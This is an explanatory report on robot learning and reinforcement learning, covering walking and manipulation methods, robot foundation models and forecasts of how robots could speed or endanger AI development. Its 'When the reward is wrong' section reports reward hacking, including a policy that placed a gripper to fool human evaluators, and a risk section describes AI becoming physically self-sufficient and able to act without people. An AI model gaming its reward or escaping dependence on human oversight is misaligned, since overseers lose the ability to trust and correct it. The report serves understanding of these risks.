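# How capable robots and reinforcement learning affect the pace and risks of AI development

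## What robot learning is and how it could affect the pace of AI

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a machine acquires a skill from examples or practice, instead of an engineer programming it by hand. The robot arms used on production lines since the later twentieth century mostly don't need it, because their owners arrange the surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), contrasts those arms with self-driving cars, delivery robots and walking machines, which meet situations that nobody could list in advance. Engineers increasingly rely on learning to prepare robots for such situations.

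AI systems that exist only on computers depend on people to build their chips and power stations and to run laboratory experiments. Robots that could do this work might speed up AI development, or they might arrive too late to make much difference. Either way, they would let AI systems do more in the physical world, including more harm.

### How a robot gets its behaviour

A robot has sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and gauges in its joints, that measure the machine and its surroundings, and actuators, such as motors, that move it. The policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Gammelli and colleagues write it as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u when the robot and its surroundings are in state x. A policy can be a simple lookup table, but in current robot learning it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's many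 internal numbers.

Each action changes what the sensors register next, so sensing and acting form a fast loop. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the software searches about 30 camera frames a second for objects and revises the planned path about 10 times a second, while the flight controller runs about 200 times a second. It is hard to run very large models at these rates. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 438 articles, lists slow responses and high computing costs among the drawbacks of using them in robots.

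The oldest way to obtain a policy is for an engineer to write it, by describing the robot's body and its contact with the world in equations and then deriving a controller from them. This works well in a known setting. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that it is difficult elsewhere because somebody has to decide which features of a large amount of sensor data matter and how each should affect the motors. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), which presents a free software library for training robots, adds that errors in one hand-built module compound in the next, and that simplified equations of physical contact work better on a factory line than in a house.

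Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, usually by people. Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot remotely. Companies also use teleoperation for work the robot cannot do alone. In the simplest version of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, the data pair each state with the expert's action, and training reduces the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. Cadene and colleagues report that one popular small model performs well on a single task after as few as 50 demonstrations, though it needs retraining whenever the conditions change. These policies typically fail by drifting, when a small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered and it then makes a larger error. One remedy is to let the robot run, have the expert mark the right action for every state it reached, and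 train again on the enlarged dataset.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, adjusting it to earn more of a numerical reward. The robot tries actions without being shown the right one, and training favours policies (rules for choosing actions) with a larger expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Engineers write a reward instead of describing the behaviour, and a badly written reward can lead to behaviour they didn't intend. For example, a robot rewarded only for the height of a box could do well by throwing it. Trial and error can also break a real machine or hurt someone nearby, so engineers do much of the training in a physics simulator. They then run the resulting policy on a real robot, a step called simulation-to-reality transfer.

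These methods can be combined. Cadene and colleagues cite work in which a robot practised by reinforcement learning while a person stepped in at chosen moments. It reached near-perfect success on difficult handling tasks after one to two hours on the real machine. Developers also build robot foundation models by pretraining them on broad data and then adapting them to many robot tasks. They hope these models will generalise, meaning that they will succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.

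### Carrying a box upstairs

The phrase "capable robot" is too coarse. Even to carry a box upstairs, a robot has to solve at least three problems, and current methods are better at some than others.

Climbing stairs while holding a weight in front is a locomotion task in which the ground may be steep but doesn't move. Controllers derived from equations long dominated locomotion, but according to *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning is now the standard method for robots with legs, wheels or both. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) credits it with policies that cope with uneven ground, shoves and even a failed joint without reprogramming.

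Holding the box is manipulation, which includes grasping, moving, assembling or otherwise handling objects. Cardboard sags, the contents slide, and the robot's hands hide the places where they touch the box. The box responds to everything the robot does, and different boxes respond differently.

Planning is choosing and ordering steps, such as opening the door before picking up the box, setting the box down on the landing to free a hand, and remembering which room it was for. Some robotics companies hope others will solve this problem. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, says he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long plans while robotics companies build skills lasting five to ten minutes. The article casts doubt on such a clean division, since people often change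 a plan because of something they noticed with their hands. A video of a robot bounding up a staircase is evidence about its locomotion, but it shows little about whether the robot could get the box to the right room.

### What "the pace of AI" means

People who disagree about whether robots will speed up AI are sometimes measuring different things. At least three are worth keeping apart.

Most people who talk about the pace of AI have in mind the capability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models of their time. Researchers measure this capability with tests, for instance by the difficulty or length of the tasks a model completes.

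AI development also depends on chips, electric power, data and the labour of researchers. Analysts often combine chips and algorithms into a single measure, effective compute, which counts halving the computation an algorithm needs as equal to doubling the chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that effective compute for training doubles about every three months. Robot technology seems to improve more slowly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) guess that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, compared with about two years for the computation that a dollar of AI chips buys and a year or less for AI algorithms. Their figure for robots rests on cost estimates by the bank Goldman Sachs, and they call their paper a rough research note.

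The third measure is spread through the economy, which has its own delays for robots. Robert Playter, then chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that customers typically need two to three years to adjust their operations to robots (Broadband Breakfast, *CES2026*, 2026). In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect AI in physical machines to spread task by task.

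These measures can vary independently. A million robots packing parcels would change the economy substantially, but they would not make frontier models more capable unless some of the proceeds, data or labour went into developing AI.

### How robots and AI could speed each other up

Robot learning might yield training methods that also improve general models, or robots at work might record a kind of experience that text lacks. Robotics and language models already share the use of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* names it as the technology behind both AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and the newer language models that reason step by step. This doesn't prove that the method came from robotics, though. Much of the recent borrowing has gone in the opposite direction, with researchers building robot policies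 using generative techniques and the foundation-model approach from work on images and language.

A second link is construction. Robots could help build chip factories and power plants, and so enlarge the inputs to AI. Forethought places this among three feedback loops, each of which might contribute to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI:

- The software feedback loop is AI improving the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI, with a delay of roughly three months to train each new leading model.
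- The loop through chip design is AI taking over the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories turn out better chips on which developers train better AI.
- The loop through chip production is AI and robots making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, with a delay of years for each new factory.

Chip production is the only feedback loop that needs robots, and Forethought expects it to be automated last. How much robots affect the pace of AI therefore depends on how much progress the other loops produce first.

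Robots could also run experiments. Software research doesn't need robots because it happens on computers, but new chips and materials have to be made and tested. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that some technologies will not accelerate until there is far more physical infrastructure for experiments, and robots could provide it. This would affect AI through hardware, by making chips better or energy cheaper.

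Advances in AI also improve robots. Psiris and colleagues describe how, between about 2018 and 2021, ready-made language and vision models helped robots recognise objects and understand requests, while hand-engineered controllers still directed their movements. Later systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce the movements themselves. A better general model can bring forward the date at which robots are good enough to build factories or run laboratories, though improving a robot does not by itself speed up AI. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a note inviting research proposals on neglected topics in AI safety, asks whether robots could reach that point suddenly.

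### Four views

Forecasters and roboticists weigh these links very differently.

Forethought expects progress in AI software to speed up before robots matter. Davidson and Hadshar agree, and expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work.

Another view is that intelligence becomes general by acting in a world, so AI with a body would learn things it cannot get from text. The best-known proponents of a related view are Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, and his former student David Silver. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, as The Decoder reported, calls for agents that learn by doing, though its examples include mathematics, which needs no body.

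Others expect robots to remove the physical limits on growth through an industrial explosion, a rapid rise in physical production as automated factories and robots make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar also defend this view. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a physical economy that doubles every week.

Sceptics think physical work will stay slow for a long time. Understanding AI foresees "many years — maybe even decades" of obstacles for humanoid robots. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote in an essay that today's humanoids will not learn real dexterity, however much money is spent on training them. The essay is quoted in 24 Chasa's *Учени*, a Bulgarian press report.

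Davidson and Hadshar belong in two of these camps because they forecast a software stage followed by a factory stage. A sceptic about robots can accept the first stage but reject the second. Much of the dispute over the second stage is about the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of robots, or their yearly production where stated, to double. Davidson and Hadshar say the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently. They tentatively estimate that doubling will take about one year once AI supplies abundant cognitive labour and robots build robots.

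### Risk without a change of pace

Robots could make AI more dangerous even if they never sped up its development. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* notes that an AI system today mostly has to work through people to do physical harm, and that the most dangerous acts need several people to cooperate. Cheap and dexterous robots would remove that need. In time, they could also make AI self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Such an AI system would no longer endanger itself by turning against people, because it wouldn't need them to keep it running.

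The note considers a robot army, but suggests that a system able to attack particular world leaders, or to run a biological laboratory alone, may be enough for catastrophe. These thresholds are judgements, not measurements. The note also concedes that AI systems can already persuade some people to act for them, so their need for people to do physical tasks limits them less than it seems to. But none of the harms it describes requires frontier models to improve faster than they do now, because a model of fixed ability becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to a machine that can open doors and handle laboratory equipment.

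## How reinforcement learning teaches a robot to move

Early attempts to train legged robots by reinforcement learning were slow and hard on the machines. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur by letting the real machine practise, so they needed an algorithm that learned from few attempts. Other groups moved the practice into simulators, where a policy for difficult ground took between 12 and 120 hours to train. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) then simulated thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor (GPU) and cut the training time to under 20 minutes.

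That work is five years old, and researchers have gone well beyond it. But most of its parts are still in common use and the paper gives nearly every setting, so it is a good example for following the method step by step.

### Observations, actions and rewards

The robot in the example is ANYmal, a four-legged machine about the size of a large dog. It receives a command giving its speed and direction, which it has to follow over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Fifty times a second, the policy receives an observation consisting of the command, the speed and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the position and velocity of every joint, the policy's previous action, and the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot.

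The action is a target position for each joint. A simple controller turns the gap between the target and the actual position into motor torque, with a larger gap producing more torque. During training, the policy gives a bell curve of possible targets for each joint, and the software draws one at random, so the robot keeps trying slightly different movements.

After every step the simulator computes a reward, which in this case is a weighted sum of nine terms.

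| What the term concerns | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the commanded speed | exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25) | 1 |
| Keeping to the commanded turning rate | exp(−(turning error)² / 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Bouncing up and down | −(vertical speed)² | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 |
| Fast or jerky joints | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint speeds)² | 0.001 |
| Effort | −(joint torques)² | 0.00002 |
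| Abrupt changes of target | −(rate of change of joint targets)² | 0.25 |
| Knocking knees or shanks | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Taking long steps | time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s | 2 |

The software multiplies each weight by the length of a time step, so a robot that keeps exactly to its commanded speed earns one point per simulated second from the first term. With an error of 0.1 metres per second it earns 96% of that, with an error of 0.5 it earns 37%, and with an error of 1 it earns about 2%. Of the terms here, the torque term comes closest to penalizing energy use. Its weight is tiny because torques are large numbers and the formula squares them.

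The reward has no term for falling. When the robot's body hits the ground, the simulator ends the attempt and starts another, so the robot loses whatever reward it would have earned by staying up. The size of that loss depends on the discount factor γ, which Rudin and colleagues set to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for 61% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for 8%. A robot that followed its commands perfectly would earn 0.03 points per step from the two tracking terms, so by falling it would lose roughly 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3 points, before penalties. If the penalties were so heavy that an average step lost points, ending the attempt early would raise the total and training would favour falling over.

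The discount also limits what the robot can learn, because consequences more than a few seconds away hardly affect training. The robot can still learn to recover from a stumble, but this training is poorly suited to choosing a route through a building.

### The policy update

Rudin and colleagues used these rewards to update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains the policy network together with a second network, the critic, which estimates V(x), the discounted reward that the robot can expect from state x onward.

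After each step, the software compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

A positive δ means that the step went better than expected. Since an action can also pay off a little later, the algorithm adds up the surprises that follow it, with shrinking weights, to get the action's advantage:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is another number between 0 and 1, which Rudin and colleagues set to 0.95. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It is hard to know how far to change the policy in each update, because the data come from the policy before the update and give little information about how a very different policy would perform. When Schulman and colleagues reused the same data for several rounds of adjustment without limiting the changes, the changes were often large enough to ruin the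 policy.

PPO therefore limits how much can be gained from any one batch of data. Let ρₜ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so that ρₜ = 1 means no change. The algorithm maximises the average over all recorded steps of

min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is usually about 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10 and the action turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, and after that there is nothing more to gain. For an action that turned out badly, the gain stops once its probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of the good action has dropped to 0.05, the formula uses the unclipped value, so the algorithm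 still has a reason to bring it back up.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The average without clipping was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one. Developers have since used the same objective on language models, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

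### Thirty-four days of practice in twenty minutes

In the run that produced the final walking policy, 4,096 simulated robots each ran for 24 time steps, the algorithm updated the policy, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times. That makes about 147 million time steps. At 50 a second, they amount to about 34 days of experience, which took under 20 minutes to compute.

Each robot practised for only 36,000 steps, or 12 minutes. A single simulated robot therefore moved at roughly the speed of a real one, and nearly all the gain came from running thousands side by side. The GPU made this possible because it handled the physics, the rewards and the network training without sending data back and forth to the main processor.

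Adding robots helps only up to a point. Rudin and colleagues tried between 128 and 16,384 robots while holding the amount of data per update constant. With few robots, each one supplied a long run of nearly identical moments, and the policy was slightly worse. With too many, each run was too short for the algorithm to connect an action with its consequences, and performance fell sharply. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

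The ground also got harder as the robots improved. Stairs began with steps 5 centimetres high and went up to 20. A robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance went back to an easier one. In simulation, a robot using the finished policy almost always climbed 20-centimetre stairs, which were close to the limit of what its legs could reach. It couldn't climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, though it often managed to slide down them.

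One person with a laptop can now do this kind of training. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall on a laptop GPU, using 2,048 copies and about 13,500 updates, or 154 days of experience by the same arithmetic. The form of the reward has changed less. *Around the World* (2026) again rewards a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams for keeping to a commanded speed, and penalises torque and abrupt changes of action.

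Choosing the weights still takes many attempts, and AI has started to do some of this work. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran a long series of experiments on four-legged walking. It diagnosed a fault that froze the simulator, copied four reward terms from an openly available implementation, and varied one setting at a time. With its best settings, 97% of attempts lasted until the time limit, and five repeat runs on three GPUs gave the same result. This is a modest example of general AI speeding up robotics, because the agent was tuning a known method for a problem people had already solved.

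### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Researchers usually address this by randomly varying the simulated physics, so that the policy can't rely on any one set of errors. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different coefficient of friction between 0.5 and 1.25. They shoved the robots every ten seconds, changing their speed by up to a metre per second in each direction, and added noise to the sensors, including errors of up to 10 centimetres in the height of the ground. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. The ANYmal robot's motors contain springs that are hard to describe in equations, so the researchers used a separate neural network to predict the motors' torque.

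The policy then ran on the real robot with no further training, and ANYmal walked up and down stairs. The map of the ground that the real robot builds from laser scans was worse than the simulated one, and Rudin and colleagues had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They measured success rates only in simulation.

Another remedy uses information that only the simulator can provide, such as the exact friction under each foot and the true shape of the ground. In the teacher-student method, engineers first train a teacher policy with this information, which makes the task easier to learn. They then train a student policy to produce the same actions from the sensors that a real robot has, often with a short history of readings. The history helps the student infer some of the missing information. For example, a foot that keeps slipping suggests a slippery floor. *LadderMan* (2026) applies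 a version of this method to humanoids on ladders, combining several expert policies into one that works from a depth camera.

Training a teacher and then a student takes time, and the student doesn't learn everything the teacher learned. Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to avoid both problems by training the two together. According to the news site Finance.ua, their two-legged robot crossed sand, gravel, wet grass and stairs that it had not encountered in training, while the researchers pushed and pulled it.

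Training can also use the simulator's information without a teacher. The critic runs only during training, so it can receive the full state of the simulation while the policy receives only sensor readings. A team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance trained a football-playing humanoid this way.

### Humanoids in 2026

The football study, *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science Robotics* in August 2026, according to the robot maker's press release (Newsfile, 2026). The robot, a Booster T1 that is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, had to find a ball with its own camera, walk to it and kick it into a goal.

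When a robot walks, its camera shakes and it loses sight of the ball. Wang and colleagues built these faults into the simulator, so that the policy trained on late, noisy and missing sightings. One network condensed the last second of observations into 64 numbers, and another learned to reconstruct the ball's true position from them. This cut the typical error in the ball's position just before a kick from 34 to 19 centimetres. Because goals are rare at the start of training, the robot also earned reward for getting closer to the ball and for moving it towards the goal. A further network compared the robot's movements with recorded human ones and rewarded it for moving similarly.

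On the real robot, 80 to 90% of attempts from positions near the goal succeeded, and 60 to 70% from further back. These rates were similar to those in simulation, but there were only ten attempts per position, so one miss changes a rate by ten percentage points. The robot never fell in these trials. The difference in speed is clearer. The policy took about 1.5 seconds to reach and kick a ball from any direction, while a hand-programmed strategy from the runner-up in the RoboCup robot football competition took 2 seconds when the robot faced the goal and about 5 when the goal was behind it. The Tsinghua team also won two tournaments in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11, but the policy was one module in a larger system and wasn't solely responsible for the wins.

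The policy has no information about other players. It cannot pass or dribble, and it succeeded less often when the ball rolled faster than half a metre per second.

*Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from ETH Zurich, describes a way to get a humanoid robot over obstacles that require hands and knees as well as feet. The central idea is to plan only the contacts, meaning which part of the body should touch which spot and when, and to let reinforcement learning find the movements in between.

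Training had three stages and began with 13.2 minutes of motion data. A policy first learned to reproduce the contacts in those recordings. A second network, the planner, then learned to predict suitable contacts for the hands, elbows, knees, feet and pelvis from a map of the ground and a goal position. Finally, both trained on thousands of generated obstacles that had no recordings, and successful attempts became new training examples for the planner. This last stage raised the success rate by 54.8 percentage points on terrain that gives the robot only a few small supports for its hands and feet, such as the rungs of a ladder.

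He and colleagues compared the new system with the closest earlier method, which generates the motion of the whole body in advance and then follows it. On eight simulated courses that mixed gaps, narrow supports, ladders and boxes, the new system succeeded in 92.5% of attempts and the earlier one in 58.8%. The simulations left out sensor noise, random variation in physics and control delays, so these figures measure how well each system chooses its movements under ideal conditions. A real Unitree G1 humanoid climbed ladders, vaulted over thin walls and got up after falls, but the researchers reported no success rates for these demonstrations. People also had to set intermediate goals for the robot on the most irregular ground.

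### Why walking suits trial and error

Walking takes little computation to simulate because the robot is a set of rigid parts whose measurements engineers know, and in ordinary walking only the feet touch anything. Calculating contacts takes up much of a simulator's running time, so Rudin and colleagues kept only the necessary contact surfaces.

The goal is also easy to state. Speed is a single number that the simulator measures exactly, and it provides feedback at every step, long before the robot can walk well. Football and climbing are harder in this respect. Wang and colleagues had to add rewards for partial progress, and He and colleagues argue that rewards alone give too little guidance for movements of the whole body. Both groups used recordings of human motion, which ANYmal's training had not required.

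Finally, walking tolerates small errors. A foot that lands three centimetres off target on a floor still carries the robot's weight, and the next step can correct the mistake, but the same error on a ladder may mean missing the rung. This is probably why planned contacts had an especially large advantage on terrain with few supports. A shot from the back of the football field also leaves little room for error, since it misses the goal if it is more than ten degrees off. Progress in walking is therefore a poor guide to progress in handling objects, where small errors matter more.

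### When the reward is wrong

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case from work with DeepMind, in which people judged behaviour instead of writing a reward formula. An evaluator chose the better clip from each pair of short videos, and the software inferred a reward from these choices. In one simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

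*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and notes that the evaluators had only one camera angle. The policy didn't need a concept of deception to fool them. Random variation produced many gripper positions, people preferred the clips that looked like a grasp, and training made the positions in those clips more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

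A reward formula can also go wrong. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped walking robot in the film *Interstellar*. Its designers wanted it to roll, so they rewarded it for spinning. When the spinning reward outweighed the others, the robot earned it by rocking in place instead of rolling.

Bora's simulated humanoid shows how hard such errors can be to notice. Its reward for keeping to a commanded speed used the same bell-shaped formula as ANYmal's, with the same width. The curve is flat at the top, so a robot told to stand still keeps 85% of the reward while drifting at 0.2 metres per second. If stepping forward makes balancing even slightly easier, creeping forward earns more total reward than standing still, and the simulated robot crept forward whenever its commanded speed was zero. A real robot with this fault would be a heavy machine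 that keeps moving when somebody orders it to stop. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the simulated robot's drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

In another of Bora's runs, the reward had no term for the waist joint because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The waist twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there. This policy still had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 vs. 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% vs. 5.3% of cases), so anyone who looked only at the training statistics would have kept the wrong policy. These results come from one author and one simulated robot, but the argument about the flat curve is mathematical and applies wherever engineers use that formula without a correction.

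Tests can mislead in the same way. When Bora tested the humanoid with pushes from one side, it fell after 88% of gentle pushes and 50% of pushes four times as fast. All the simulated robots had started together, so every push came at the same point in the stride. With random timing and pushes from four directions, the walking robot fell after 3% of gentle pushes and 47% of strong ones.

Engineers usually deal with reward errors one at a time, as they see them. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) added a large penalty for its four-legged robot after earlier policies had driven joints to their limits, and another after the lower legs had scraped the ground when the robot walked backwards. Penalties can also do harm when they stay in place too long. *SHOES* (2026), which adapts a trained four-legged robot to hardware changes, reports that keeping the original gait and posture rewards during this adaptation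 led the robot to stand still or walk too cautiously.

General AI models might spare engineers some of this work by watching a robot and scoring its progress, but so far their scores have been unreliable. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), policies trained on scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed through reward hacking, which means they raised the score without completing the task. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though built for robotics, also made mistakes when scoring real robots, some of them during reinforcement learning. It gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and full marks to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it.

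## Why handling objects is harder, and what robots could do in 2026

A robot crossing a room can stray 10 centimetres from its path and still arrive, but a hand that is 10 centimetres off cannot pick up a glass. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why robots that mainly move around are already in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects are still in laboratories.

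Some tasks leave far less room for error. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a robot used an electric screwdriver to drive a screw three millimetres wide, which required sub-millimetre accuracy. The tip of the screwdriver was about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so tilting the tool by one degree moved the tip by almost two millimetres.

Handling also depends on contact, which is hard to simulate. Whether a box slips out of a gripper depends on the friction between them, how much the cardboard and the fingertips deform, and exactly where they touch. A small error in any of these can make the robot drop the box. Soft objects such as shirts and cables are even harder because they change shape whenever the robot touches them.

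Success is also harder to score, because no sensor measures how well a robot has folded a shirt. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a person watched each attempt and marked it a success or failure at the end. The difficult part of a task lasted 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 time steps, so the robot got a single mark for hundreds of actions.

Objects also vary widely. Language models cope with variety because they train on much of the text on the internet, but there is no similar record of physical action. Videos show people handling objects but don't record the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), the roboticist Ken Goldberg has argued that robotics cannot obtain internet-scale data that pairs observations with motor commands.

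### How developers build a robot foundation model

Developers try to make up for the missing data by starting from a vision-language model already trained on text and images. Such a model can recognise a teapot and has learned that people fill it with water, so developers need the robot data only to teach it the movements.

Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, works this way. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, combines Google's open Gemma 3 model (4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) and an "action expert" (860 million parameters), according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

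Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version, π0.6, which receives up to four camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings. Its action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a movement that fits the situation. This technique, which image generators also use, helps here because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average movement would hit the cup, while one that starts from random numbers can settle on either side.

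The model produces actions in chunks of 50, enough for one second. The robot carries out the first 20 or so, and then the model produces a new chunk. This lets a model with billions of parameters control a robot 50 times a second, though it would be too slow if it produced one action at a time.

The robot data come mostly from teleoperation. Physical Intelligence pretrains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, and then usually trains the model further on a specific task. For the screwdriver task and three similar ones, this further training took between one and ten hours of new demonstrations each. With π0.7, the company also labels each recording with its quality and speed, so the model can learn from slow or failed attempts that developers might otherwise throw away.

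Some evidence suggests that pretraining is worthwhile. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all the tasks, a pretrained model that had received further training on them did at least as well as models built for a single task. General-purpose models can also direct robots, but Anthropic found that they handle objects far better through a pretrained robot policy than by controlling the arm directly.

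### Practice on the real robot

A policy that only copies people also copies their hesitations and has trouble outperforming its demonstrations. Physical Intelligence therefore also trains the policy with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts.

PPO, the algorithm that trained the walking robot ANYmal, doesn't fit these models well because it relies on the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a model that refines random numbers into a movement. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by training a second network to estimate, from any moment in a task, how long the robot would need to finish. An action that shortens the expected time has a positive advantage, and knocking something over has a negative one. The software adds a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", to each recorded action, and the model trains on all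 of them. When the robot performs a task, its instructions include the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled how many the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

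The most recent reinforcement-learning study that Physical Intelligence lists among its publications is the one with the screwdriver. Xu and colleagues wanted a robot to improve within hours, which is too little time to retrain a model with billions of parameters. So they froze the model and trained an extra network to compress its internal representation of the scene into one short list of numbers, the "RL token". Two small networks then learned from this summary. One, the critic, estimated the chance that a set of actions would lead to success, counting later success for slightly less. The other, the actor, took the actions that the large model proposed and edited them. Training adjusted the actor to make this quantity as small as possible:

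−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is what the robot senses, ã is the chunk that the large model proposed, a is the actor's edited version, Q is the critic's estimate, and β sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. The actor changes the proposal only where doing so raises Q enough to outweigh the penalty, so the robot practises variations on a reasonable movement instead of moving at random. Early in training, before the critic's estimates are reliable, the actor could do well by copying the proposal. The researchers prevented this by removing the proposal from the actor's input in a random share of the training examples.

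The four tasks were driving the screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Practice raised the success rate on the hardest part of the screwdriver task from 20% to 65%, and made the robot up to three times faster on the critical parts of the tasks. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a typical attempt at the Ethernet task took about 4.6 seconds before practice and 1.3 after, while people operating the robot remotely needed about 2.9. Before practice, the robot would approach the socket, back off and try again. Afterward, it pushed the plug in and wiggled it if it caught, which none of the demonstrations had shown.

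Training on the cable took two hours but used only 15 minutes of robot data, because most of the time went on resetting the scene and other overhead. To improve the robot's skill at one stage of one task, Xu and colleagues also needed a person to score every attempt, correct the robot at times, and decide when the small networks should take over from the large one.

### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

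Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published Rivière and Denain's review in February 2026. Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks and rated the best robot of any shape at each one on a five-level scale. They left out robots that follow a script or have a remote operator.

| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
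| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world in a limited area or role | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
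| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their economic value | Picking warehouse items; inspecting things underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but warehouse picking was the only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks that had. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, makes each movement almost as fast as a person does. It works in an area without people and calls for help with the rare item it can't manage. Warehouse picking suits robots because the company can arrange the building around them.

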